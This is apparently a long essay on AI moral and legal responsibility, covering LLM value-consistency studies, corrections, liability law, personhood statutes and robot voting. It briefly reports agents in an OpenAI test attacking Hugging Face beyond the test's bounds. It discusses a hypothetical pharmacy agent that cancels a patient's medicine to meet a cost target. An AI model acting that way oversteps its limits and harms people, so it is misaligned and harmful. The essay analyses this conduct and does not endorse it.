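*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used this method on three leading models, with medical cases that set one value against another. The researchers reworded the phrases that expressed a patient's values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words but keeping the meaning. The models changed their decisions less than 9% of the time, which was statistically no different from the 3% rate when the question was repeated unchanged. The rate rose sharply when the researchers reversed the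 values, for example by making a patient prefer treatment B to treatment A, so in both tests the models behaved as a system that follows the moral content of a case should.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that all seven models studied could give different advice depending on whether the same facts were presented as a gain or a loss. For example, a surgeon might say that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation or that 10 die. Ordinary paraphrase does not expose this weakness. With the standard wording, switching between gains and losses changed the kind of advice given in 36.8% of comparisons. When the researchers put the problems in conversational language, the rate was 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

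The two findings are compatible, because describing the same outcomes in terms of deaths instead of survival keeps the numbers but shifts the emphasis. Together they show that a model can pass one test of irrelevant wording and fail another, and that models differ a great deal. Failing the second test doesn't show that a model understands nothing, since the same change in wording also sways people, including doctors.

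The ladder test is another way to tell competence from imitation. It varies only the amount of one thing that ought to matter, and models have no familiar verdict to repeat for each of the seven steps. Models that reasoned first had no reversals in 89% of sequences about life and species, but in only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing the disagreements in the text they learned from, since people argue more about religion than about whether to save lives.

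Part of what looks like moral judgement in these systems may be an average of other people's judgements. A child raised among quarrelling relatives might be just as inconsistent as a model, but she can notice the inconsistency and try to resolve it. The most informative experiment would show a model two of its own conflicting choices, let it revise one, and check whether the revision carries over to cases that nobody mentioned. This would also test how the model responds to criticism. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

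### What happens to a correction

Suppose a language-model agent reads a user's private messages while looking for an invoice. She tells it that this was wrong, and it apologises and stops. Whether it has learned anything depends on where the correction is stored.

A correction made only in a conversation normally disappears when the conversation ends. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, do not change, and another user may suffer the same intrusion an hour later. If the agent writes itself a note, it can follow the note in later sessions, as long as it opens the file and nobody deletes it. A correction changes the weights only if the developer retrains the model, and then it may affect every user.

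Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, offer a way to sort such cases. Their first class of system reacts to its input and has no memory. The second has a memory but always handles information in the same way, which they write as

response = T[input] + noise

where T is a fixed rule. In the third class, T itself changes as a result of what the system has done. They argue that only systems of the third class can have agency, though belonging to it is not enough.

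The learning robot meets this standard better than a language model in ordinary use. The robot's scores change after a bad result, while the model's weights stay fixed and only its input text grows. Someone could object that the model handles later messages differently after a correction, so its rule appears to the user to have changed. Floridi and Sanders would accept this, since for them adaptability depends on how much detail the observer considers. Kagan and colleagues reject that answer because it would make agency depend on the observer rather than the system.

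The coding experiments suggest why a correction may be short-lived. Sen Sharma and colleagues asked how a model keeps to a step while it writes many words of code, given that its design lets it pass a signal forward only a limited number of times. They propose that the model keeps going back to the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and works out what remains, rather than carrying the goal along. When they interfered with what it read from the instructions halfway through a step, it switched to a different step. If corrections work in the same way, the agent acts on the user's complaint because the complaint is still in the text it reads.

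We would worry about a friend who needed a written reminder not to read other people's messages, although some people do manage bad habits with notes and alarms. Who controls the reminder matters more. A person usually decides which lessons to keep, but a developer can erase an agent's notes or retrain it without consulting it. Good behaviour within one conversation therefore shows that a model can respond to criticism, but not that the criticism will change what it does next week.

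### Initiative

For List, initiative comes in degrees, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. How long a system runs is a poor measure by itself, because a thermostat can work for twenty years without help and never take initiative.

Present agents clearly choose some of their own intermediate steps. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the grid, could reach several goals in sequence, including some that were only a means to others. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals led it off course. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied do not reliably stick to a goal when an unexpected obstacle appears. A more capable agent may well handle both distractions and obstacles better.

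The attack on Hugging Face is the more striking example because the agents went well beyond the test that OpenAI had set up, but the test still gave them their goal. Taking an unforeseen route to an assigned goal is a dangerous form of initiative, but it differs from choosing the goal. The competition for essays and translations is also relevant, because if a model does not try harder for outcomes it ranks highly, there is little reason to think it will pursue them unasked.

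### Which thing would be responsible?

Even if an agent had all these capacities, it could be unclear what exactly bears the responsibility, a problem that rarely arises with people. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, stop them, change their instructions and replace the weights next month. If "the AI" did wrong, it is unclear whether the wrongdoer is a single copy, the model, or the model under a particular set of instructions.

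The weights are one candidate for what to hold responsible, since they hold what the model learned. But a model with the same weights ranked lives and AI interests differently when the task changed from a bare question to a school essay. The same weights can also produce different characters. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, an internal signal that had been higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones became higher for the harmful ones. They could steer the choices of every character they tried with the same direction in the model's internal activity, so the characters share some machinery. But they found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underneath them all. Blaming the weights for what one character did may be like blaming an actor for a murder in a play, although an actor has a life outside his roles and the weights may have nothing comparable.

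Another candidate is one running instance, meaning the weights at work on a particular conversation or job. The instance is what reads the messages or places the order. But its history is mostly text, so an engineer can copy that text, give it to the same weights on two other computers, and get two instances that both "remember" performing the act.

The last candidate is the whole deployed system, which includes the weights, the standing instructions, the tools, the stored notes and the procedures for updating them. List's view that free will belongs to the whole system rules out the hardware, but it leaves open how much else belongs to the system and whether two copies are one agent.

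Suppose a pharmacy chain runs 500 copies of an agent that orders medicines. One copy, which has a target for cutting costs, cancels a heart patient's order even though it has noted that he has only two tablets left. He ends up in hospital as a result, and the chain deletes the copy that evening.

If the instance was responsible, it no longer exists, so the patient cannot question it and it cannot apologise or improve. The operator could run the same weights on the saved record and ask the new instance to explain the cancellation, but it would be strange to blame an instance that started after the harm. If the operator started two such instances, it would be stranger still to say that each had cancelled the order.

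Holding the weights responsible would mean blaming the 499 copies still running, including the one in Bristol, which has cancelled nothing. That copy would probably have done the same in the same situation, but we don't convict a man of a burglary his identical twin committed, even if he might have done it too.

Deleting the Leeds copy also does very little to protect patients. Suppose engineers replay the situation 1,000 times and the agent cancels the order in 30 of the replays, or 3%. If each of the 500 copies meets one such situation a month, the chain can expect 500 × 0.03 = 15 wrongful cancellations a month. Deleting the Leeds copy lowers that to 499 × 0.03 = 14.97, while retraining or a better instruction that cuts the rate to 0.1% lowers it to about 0.5.

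The deployed system is the only candidate that can act on that lesson. It continues to exist when a copy disappears, it can keep a record of the complaint, and it can change how every copy behaves. It could also continue after its weights are replaced, much as a company continues after its staff leave. But people set the target, approve the updates and decide what to record. Once the system includes their decisions, it is hard to distinguish from the pharmacy chain, and holding it responsible looks much like holding the chain responsible.

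The Leeds copy caused the harm, the weights are why other copies might do it again, and only the larger system can put things right. In an adult human, one body and one memory usually fill all three roles, so we rarely need a theory to decide who did something. A machine could be built the same way. An agent with a single running copy, a lasting memory and values that nobody could quietly replace would be a much clearer target of blame than today's systems, whatever else it lacked.

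The marks for the four machines are judgements about typical examples, and "disputed" means that the evidence is mixed or can be interpreted either way. The learning robot can change permanently after a penalty, but it doesn't understand complaints, so it gets only a partial mark for responding to criticism. A chess program has a clear goal but, like the language model, can run in many copies.

| Capacity | Apple sorter | Chess program | Learning robot | Language-model agent |
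|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable goals | Absent | Present | Present | Partial |
| Goals that control its actions | Absent | Present | Present | Disputed |
| Stated reasons that match the real causes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Response to moral reasons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disputed |
| Lasting change after criticism | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Initiative | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
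| A single clear bearer of responsibility | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed |

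## What the law requires of a responsible party

The heart patient can sue the pharmacy chain whose agent cancelled his tablets. He does not have to work out whether the copy of the agent running in Leeds, the weights or the whole deployed system wronged him. The chain is a legal person and has money, and a judge does not need a theory of free will to decide whether it took reasonable care.

To take the chain's place in court, a machine would have to be a legal person. It would need to have done something that counts as its own act, and usually to have been at fault. A court would also need a sanction it could impose on the machine. The apple sorter and the language-model agent differ a great deal on act and fault, but neither is a legal person or owns anything a court could take.

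### Who can be a party

Legal personality is a set of rights and duties, and lawmakers can assign some of them without the rest. The New Technologies Formation, a group of experts who reported to the European Commission on liability for AI in 2019, points out that the law may treat children differently from adults. Courts can convict companies of crimes, but companies lack many of the rights that people have. In maritime law, a creditor can often bring a claim against a ship itself, even though a ship can't think, and the court can sell the ship to pay the creditor.

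A parliament could make the robot that scored A at 0.62 a legal person, and could even give it duties but no rights. The experts think this would be useless in practice, because the loser of a civil case has to pay from assets. A patient who won £50,000 from a robot with no money would still have to cover his own hospital bills.

The statute would also have to define the new legal person. If a chain runs 500 copies of an agent, lawmakers would need to decide whether the copies are one person or 500, and what happens to a lawsuit if an engineer deletes the agent being sued.

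### A negligence claim

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused her harm. California's general rule, as its Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

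Suppose the apple sorter's gate breaks a worker's finger, and compare her claim with the heart patient's.

| Question for the court | Apple sorter | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who owed the injured person care? | The farm | The pharmacy chain |
| What did they do carelessly? | Ran the gate without a guard | Set a cost target with no check on urgent orders |
| Did this cause the harm? | Yes, a guard would have kept her hand out | Probably, a check would have caught the order |
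| Did the machine itself perform below a reasonable standard? | No, it sorted apples as usual | Arguably, since it had noted that he had two tablets left |
| Could the machine pay? | No | No |

The two machines differ only on the machine's own performance, where the agent comes close to qualifying. The standard of care depends mostly on conduct rather than state of mind. English courts expect a learner driver to drive as well as a competent one, however hard she is trying. A judge could similarly compare the cancellation with what a reasonable pharmacist would have done, without knowing whether the agent felt anything or why it cancelled the order. The agent did badly by that standard. Much of what makes it difficult to blame machines morally therefore hardly matters to the standard of care.

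In an American case of 1947 about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant is careless if he skips a precaution although

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. The pharmacy chain could expect 15 wrongful cancellations a month, or about 0.5 with better instructions. If each one does £4,000 of harm on average, better instructions prevent 14.5 × £4,000 = £58,000 of harm a month. The chain was careless by this test if writing and testing them would have cost £20,000 a month, but not if it would have cost £80,000. (Many judges would want more than arithmetic when lives are at stake.)

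A chatbot's answer has already led to a negligence claim, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

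Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline gave it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The tribunal found all five. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, so the damages came to $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the argument remarkable and rejected it. It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

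The decision is weaker authority on autonomous machines than it may seem. It does not bind other courts, and Air Canada never explained its argument. The argument would have been just as odd if an employee at the check-in desk had given the wrong answer, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers. So the tribunal did not need to ask how independent the chatbot was.

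California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section comes from the bill AB 316. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced its signing in October 2025, and the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists it among the laws in force since 1 January 2026.

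Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute does not make anybody automatically liable. A Californian pharmacy could not tell the jury that the agent acted on its own, but it could show that it had replayed 100,000 urgent orders before launch and that the agent had filled every one. If the jury decided that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, the patient's negligence claim would probably fail. Part of the responsibility gap therefore remains in cases where everyone was careful. When a machine learns, "it acted by itself" is also similar to "we could not have known", and lawyers will presumably try to present the first defence, which is barred, as the second, which is allowed.

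### Liability without fault

Strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, is the usual way to help a victim when nobody was careless. The New Technologies Formation starts from the rule that a loss stays with the victim unless there is a good reason to move it. One reason is carelessness, and another is that someone exposed others to a risk he controlled and benefited from.

In one of the experts' examples, a surgical robot injures a patient through a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen, even though the hospital took every precaution. If a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have had to compensate the patient as the surgeon's employer. The experts think it would be inconsistent to deny compensation to the robot's patient. They suggest extending the rule about employers to machines that do the work of human helpers. A court would then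 judge the robot's performance much as it judges a surgeon's, and the hospital would pay any damages.

The party who ought to pay can change as machines take over decisions. Nyholm left open how to divide responsibility for a self-driving car between its user and its manufacturer. The experts lean towards holding the manufacturer responsible, because it controls most of the driving and maintains the system.

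The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. Under the new rules, software is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

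This bears on Matthias's lift, whose manufacturer says the lift changed its own settings after installation. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. But it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

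Suppose an agent of the same kind cancels a patient's order in Lyon in 2027. The patient has to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He might have to explain billions of numbers to do so. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and he shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption. If the pharmacy developed the agent for its own use, the pharmacy counts as the manufacturer. The directive would not cover Moffatt's claim even in Lyon, because it applies to injury, damage to some property and loss of some data, but not to an overpriced ticket by itself.

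In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims that do depend on fault. The law would have created a rebuttable presumption to make it easier for victims to prove causation, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A European patient who wants to sue a careless user of AI, rather than its manufacturer, therefore still depends largely on national law.

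### A criminal charge

Most serious crimes require a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. A driver whose arm jerks during an unexpected seizure has not acted voluntarily, even if the car hits someone. List observes that judges look for the ordinary exercise of choice and control. They do not ask whether the accused could have broken the laws of nature or had controlled everything that formed his character. A human defendant who pleaded determinism would therefore fail, so the fact that the robot would take A every morning would be a weak defence on its own.

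The American Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law of many states, grades fault by whether a person causes harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Suppose the heart patient dies and a prosecutor, ignoring whether the agent is a legal person, charges it with manslaughter.

The apple sorter would already have been ruled out, because nothing inside it resembles an intention or a belief about the worker's hand. The agent canceled the order without anyone forcing it to. It was trying to cut costs, not to kill anyone, so the prosecutor would probably allege recklessness, which the Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

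The verdict could then depend on what "consciously" means. If it means only that the information was available to the agent when it decided, as in Levy's account of responsibility, the note about two tablets is strong evidence against the agent. If it means felt awareness, the prosecutor has to prove that awareness beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody has a test for it. Courts have had little reason to choose between these meanings, because in human defendants the two normally occur together.

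Replaying the case many times would show how often the agent makes the same choice, which a jury never learns about a human defendant. If the agent cancels the order in 30 of 1,000 replays, the prosecutor can argue that the cancellation was no freak accident, and the defence can argue that the agent filled the order 970 times and that the fatal run was a slip. It is not obvious how a jury should weigh this evidence.

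The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy describes three ways in which criminal law could apply to AI:

- A person uses the machine as an innocent instrument, as when an adult sends a small child to steal. If a nurse programs the agent to cancel her enemy's tablets, the nurse is the criminal.
- A programmer or user did not plan the crime but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of what the machine was doing.
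- The machine itself is guilty, because it carried out the act and had the required state of mind.

The first two need no new theory, since the guilty party is a person. In defence of the third, Hallevy treats knowledge as receiving and processing facts, which machines can do. Taken literally, this means the apple sorter has knowledge, because it receives and processes a width. A stricter definition would require the system to use the fact to work out what its action would lead to. The agent might meet that definition, at least when it plans, but the sorter would not. Criminal courts do not usually require proof that a defendant felt that his act was wrong, so a machine's lack of any grasp of morality need not rule out a conviction. But courts make exceptions for young children and for some defendants whose mental illness kept them from knowing that what they did was wrong, and the agent's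 lawyer could cite both.

The greatest difficulty is how to punish the agent. Hallevy suggests deletion as the counterpart of execution, and a period out of use as the counterpart of prison. But deleting the Leeds copy leaves 499 others running, and switching the agent off for a year deprives it of nothing that it is known to value. The chain, which paid for the agent, would bear the loss, much as it would bear a fine.

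In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue against convicting AI systems, though they take the case for it more seriously than many critics do. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds in the ordinary sense. Convicting an AI might be a public statement to victims that what happened to them was wrong, and might push the people behind the system to take more care. But Abbott and Sarch think smaller changes to the laws that apply to people would achieve most of these benefits without the trouble of creating a new kind of defendant. The New Technologies Formation cites them in arguing for new laws directed at individuals rather than a new category of legal person.

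The argument about victims has some support in public opinion. In the survey by Gabriel Lima and colleagues mentioned earlier, people wanted to punish automated agents but thought it impracticable. Their wish to punish suggests that a conviction would meet a real demand, but their doubts suggest that it might not satisfy anyone for long. A public trial of the company that deployed the agent could express the same condemnation and end in a fine that somebody has to pay.

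### What a company has that a robot lacks

Companies are a precedent for a responsible party without consciousness of its own. In their book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use a puzzle about voting to answer the objection that a company is only a name for its members, who make all the real decisions.

Suppose three directors have to decide whether their company should fit a guard to a machine. They agree that it should if the danger is serious and the guard would work, and not otherwise.

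| Director | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Should we fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the company adopted the majority's answer to every question, it would accept that the danger is serious and that the guard would work, but still refuse to fit it. It could not give an injured worker a coherent reason for refusing. One remedy is to let the votes on the first two questions determine the answer to the third. The company then fits the guard, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

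List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can have judgements that do not simply copy those of its members. They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is right and wrong in that choice, and has enough control to act on its judgement. These conditions do not require the group to have a mind with experiences.

But a company has people in it, as Véliz could point out, and a court often decides what the company intended by looking at what one of them intended. In American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee committed in the course of her job, at least partly for the company's benefit. English law has traditionally looked to senior managers. In such cases the law attributes a person's guilty mind to the company. With a robot, the only people whose guilty minds it could attribute are those whom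 the prosecutor could charge directly.

Sanctions on a company also work through its people. If a company is fined £10 million, its shareholders lose value and its managers may lose their jobs. They can foresee this and change what the company does. A fine that a robot pays from an account somebody set up for it need not have any similar effect. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder for outcomes they ranked high than for outcomes they ranked low. A system like that might rank keeping its money above losing it whenever it is asked, but take no extra care to avoid losing it.

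A company is also easy to find because it has a name, an address and officers who can receive a complaint. It normally cannot avoid a judgment by replacing its staff. Lawmakers could register machines in a similar way, but registration alone would not give a machine any assets, or people to act for it.

### Money and duties for machines

Money is the easiest of these missing things to supply. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. Suppose a grandmother leaves £200,000 in trust for her six-year-old granddaughter. A program could do nearly everything the trustee must do, which is to keep the money in a cheap index fund, pay the girl's school fees and give her the rest when she turns 18.

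One objection is that a trustee who mismanages the money has to repay it, and an AI has nothing to repay it with. Solum replies that the AI could carry insurance. Another objection is that a trustee may have to use judgement when something unexpected happens, such as the child needing an expensive operation that the grandmother never considered. A human could step in at such moments, but if a human makes every difficult decision, the program seems to be the human's software rather than the trustee.

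Trusteeship is a favourable case because the machine already holds money that could pay the premiums. A self-driving car has no such money. The New Technologies Formation considers what would happen if the car itself were liable for accidents, and asks who would insure it or give it any assets. A fund would also cap what victims could recover. If the car had €1 million and injured people whose losses came to €4 million, they would recover a quarter of their losses. The experts expect that victims would then pursue whoever benefited from the car, much as creditors sometimes try to reach the owners of a company with no assets. Courts would again have to decide which person should pay.

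The experts were responding to an idea in the European Parliament's (2017) resolution on robotics. Parliament asked the Commission to study several possible solutions, one of which was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", though only in the long run. The other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Parliament also insisted that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human. It held that the more a robot could learn and the longer its training lasted, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be, which is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

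The idea never became law. Three years later, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody could trace the harm to a particular decision, it recommended making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable. CDSL's *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a university blog post, calls this a mistake that leaves "ad hoc patches" to existing law. But patches that get the patient paid seem better than a tidier system in which the defendant has no money to pay him.

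In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers should design the agents to refuse to break the law. The pharmacy agent would then have to cut costs without violating a ban on endangering patients. The duty would be useful even if no court punished the agent, because engineers could use it as a standard to build and test against. But the duty may not have to belong to the agent, since a regulator could require the developer to sell only agents that meet the same standard.

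Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein instead argue for giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits. Their main reason is safety, since a system that can gain from peaceful trade has less reason to fight people. As a side effect, the system would own property that a court could take away. The proposal makes most sense for systems with lasting goals of their own, and the evidence that current models have such goals is mixed. If a system has no such goals, its property would in practice serve whoever writes its instructions, and that person could easily use the system to keep assets away from creditors.

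### Statutes against machine persons

Several American states are ruling out such arrangements in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature had passed another by 20 April.

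The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, the bill would also bar them from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, and would hold human owners or developers responsible for any harm. The bill was in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.

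The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and too categorical, and that they permanently close the question of AI personhood. The last point is overstated, since a later legislature can repeal a statute. But the laws do conflate legal status with the capacity to feel. A legislature can decide by vote whether a machine may own a bank account, but not whether it feels anything. A declaration that it feels nothing would be no better evidence than the machine's own claim to have feelings.

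The declaration of nonsentience isn't needed for liability. Companies aren't sentient either, and Ohio lets them own property and stand trial. The bill's practical effects would come from its ban on owning property and its rule that people answer for harm, and both would work just as well without the word "nonsentient". A patient in Ohio whose tablets an agent had cancelled couldn't sue the agent, but he would lose nothing because he could still sue the pharmacy.

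## Why choosing does not earn a vote

Whether someone can vote depends on criteria such as age and citizenship, not on the ability to choose between options. A nine-year-old makes choices all day but can't vote, and a French engineer living in Tokyo can't vote for Japan's parliament. Even proof that a robot freely chose one option over another would therefore not entitle it to vote.

### What a vote rests on

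Arguments about who should vote appeal mainly to four things:

- Interests: the result can make the person's life go better or worse.
- Subjection to the laws: she has to obey what the winners decide.
- Membership: she belongs to the community that is governing itself.
- Political judgement: she can understand roughly what the candidates offer and choose between them for reasons.

The law professor Wright, in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)*, distinguishes two kinds of interest. Something is in your objective interest if it is good for you, whether or not you know it. You have a subjectively adopted interest in something if you care about it. Wright thinks a being must have both to deserve a constitutional right. A robot might raise an umbrella before it rains because of its program, without minding whether it rusts. Even a conscious robot that knew it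 was about to be shut down permanently would have little claim to stay on if it had no plans or hopes. A being with both kinds of interest would probably want a vote to protect them.

A nine-year-old has a stake in how the government runs schools, has to obey the law and is usually a citizen, but she lacks political judgement. Age is only a rough guide to that judgement. Austria lets people vote at 16, and some 14-year-olds follow politics more closely than their parents do.

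The engineer in Tokyo has the judgement to vote, pays taxes and obeys the law. Japan doesn't let her vote because she is not a citizen, but New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections after a year. Countries therefore disagree about whether long residence makes someone a member. A tourist also has to obey the law during her week in Tokyo, but hardly anyone thinks this earns her a vote.

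Some adults with severe cognitive disabilities understand no more about an election than the nine-year-old does. Yet in 2006 the British Parliament abolished the common-law rule that a person's mental state could bar her from voting. Some other countries still exclude certain adults under guardianship. One reason not to test adults is that officials have abused such tests, as they did in the American South when they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Another is that a child only has to wait to reach voting age, whereas an adult who failed might never vote. Many democracies therefore presume that adults have enough judgement and don't check.

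The table applies the same four grounds to the people and to the four machines.

| | Interests at stake | Has to obey the laws | Member of the community | Political judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-year-old citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Resident foreigner | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Adult citizen with a severe cognitive disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes little |
| Apple sorter | No | No | No | No |
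| Chess program | No | No | No | No |
| Learning robot | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Language-model agent | Disputed | Only through its owner | No | Partial |

The language-model agent's strongest claim to a vote is its political judgement, since it could compare two manifestos in seconds. But judgement is the one ground for voting that adult citizens rarely have to prove. A change in the tax on medicines would cost the pharmacy chain money, not the agent that orders them, and the law punishes the chain if the agent breaks it. It is also unclear whether the agent cares about anything an election could change, since the models Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder for outcomes they ranked high. If such an agent voted, its ballot might reflect little more than its instructions.

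### Sophia's citizenship

A government can formally make a machine a member of the community without considering any of the other grounds. On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face, built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. In Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* (2018), a collection of essays prompted by the case, the sociologist Roland Benedikter says it is unclear which rights, if any, came with Sophia's citizenship.

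The constitutional lawyer Szentgáli-Tóth writes in *Robotic personhood and its potential impact to democracy* that Sophia also received the right to vote, but he gives no source. The right would have meant little in Saudi Arabia, which has no elected national parliament. He regards the grant as largely marketing by a country that wanted to attract technology, and he notes press comments that a robot now had, in theory, more rights than Saudi women.

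The economist David Friedman, another Cato Unbound contributor, compares Sophia to Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by following a script. If he is right, Sophia had no interests for a vote to protect. Sophia's case shows that a state can call anything a citizen, which is a reason not to treat legal citizenship as proof that something deserves a vote.

### The case for some future machines

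It would be harder to deny a vote to a machine that had more than a title. Suppose it has plans of its own that laws can help or ruin, has to obey those laws for decades, cannot leave the country, and understands politics as well as an ordinary voter. People in that position would have a serious complaint if they had no vote. Anyone who wants to exclude the machine would need to explain why being a machine should make a difference.

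One possible reason to deny a machine the vote is that human voters will look after its interests, since people build robots and benefit from them. Wright says this recalls a disturbing argument against giving women the vote, that the men in their families already represented them. The men's interests often differed from the women's, and an owner's interests could likewise differ from a robot's. For example, an owner might vote to make it cheaper to delete robots.

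Another possible reason is that the machine's mind is too unlike ours for it to count as our equal. Wright answers this with the philosopher John Rawls's idea that all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are closer to the edge. If equality works like this, a machine only has to be above the threshold, as people of very different intelligence are, and does not have to match people in every ability.

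Sussman (2023), in *A Behavioral Theory of Robot Rights*, argues that a humanlike robot should have fundamental rights if nobody could tell its behaviour from that of at least one human being. The rights he lists include free expression, free movement and peaceful assembly, but not voting. The engineer in Tokyo has much the same freedoms without a vote in national elections, so one could accept Sussman's argument and still deny robots the vote.

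Membership is the most plausible ground for denying machines the vote. Szentgáli-Tóth notes that people usually acquire citizenship through their place of birth, their parents or long residence. These are hard to apply to a robot, which might have been assembled in one country and switched on in another. But the difficulties come from the present rules, and a parliament could write new ones, perhaps based on where the machine has worked for ten years. He also fears that robot voters would weaken respect for human dignity, and recalls that the emperor Caligula is said to have wanted to make his horse a consul. That comparison doesn't fit the machine in the example, which understands politics and is affected by the result.

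Szentgáli-Tóth opposes votes for robots at present but describes how a state might one day decide which ones could vote. He would sort AI systems into five levels by autonomy, consciousness, memory and other humanlike capacities, and only the top one or two levels might vote. He does not define the levels, so nobody could yet use the scheme to classify a real system. Consciousness would be especially hard to grade without an agreed test for it.

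He also suggests four more specific requirements, which he offers as a starting point for discussion:

- Autonomous thinking
- The ability to remember
- Physical integrity, which seems to mean having a body of its own
- An accountable life span, so that other people don't decide when it is on or off

Having a body seems to have little to do with whether laws can harm someone, and Szentgáli-Tóth accepts that electronic voting would make having one less important. Life span matters much more, because a person who can switch a voter off can threaten it. A secret ballot protects a human employee because her boss cannot find out how she voted, but a developer could replay a machine's decision, see which candidate it picked and retrain it before the next election. A machine whose owner can do this should not vote, however clever it is, because the owner would in effect be voting twice.

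### Ten thousand and one copies

Even a fully independent machine could upset an election by copying itself. In Cato Unbound, the law professor Ryan Calo calls this the Copy or Vote Paradox. He imagines an artificial intelligence that wakes up in the United States and claims the same rights as people to have children and to vote. It reproduces by instantly splitting in two, and it wants an immediate vote for each copy.

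In a town with 10,000 human voters, 10,001 copies of a machine could outvote all the humans combined. Starting from one machine and doubling every hour, the copies would pass that number in 14 hours, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Most elections would take far fewer copies. If one candidate led by 5,100 votes to 4,900, 201 copies could reverse the result.

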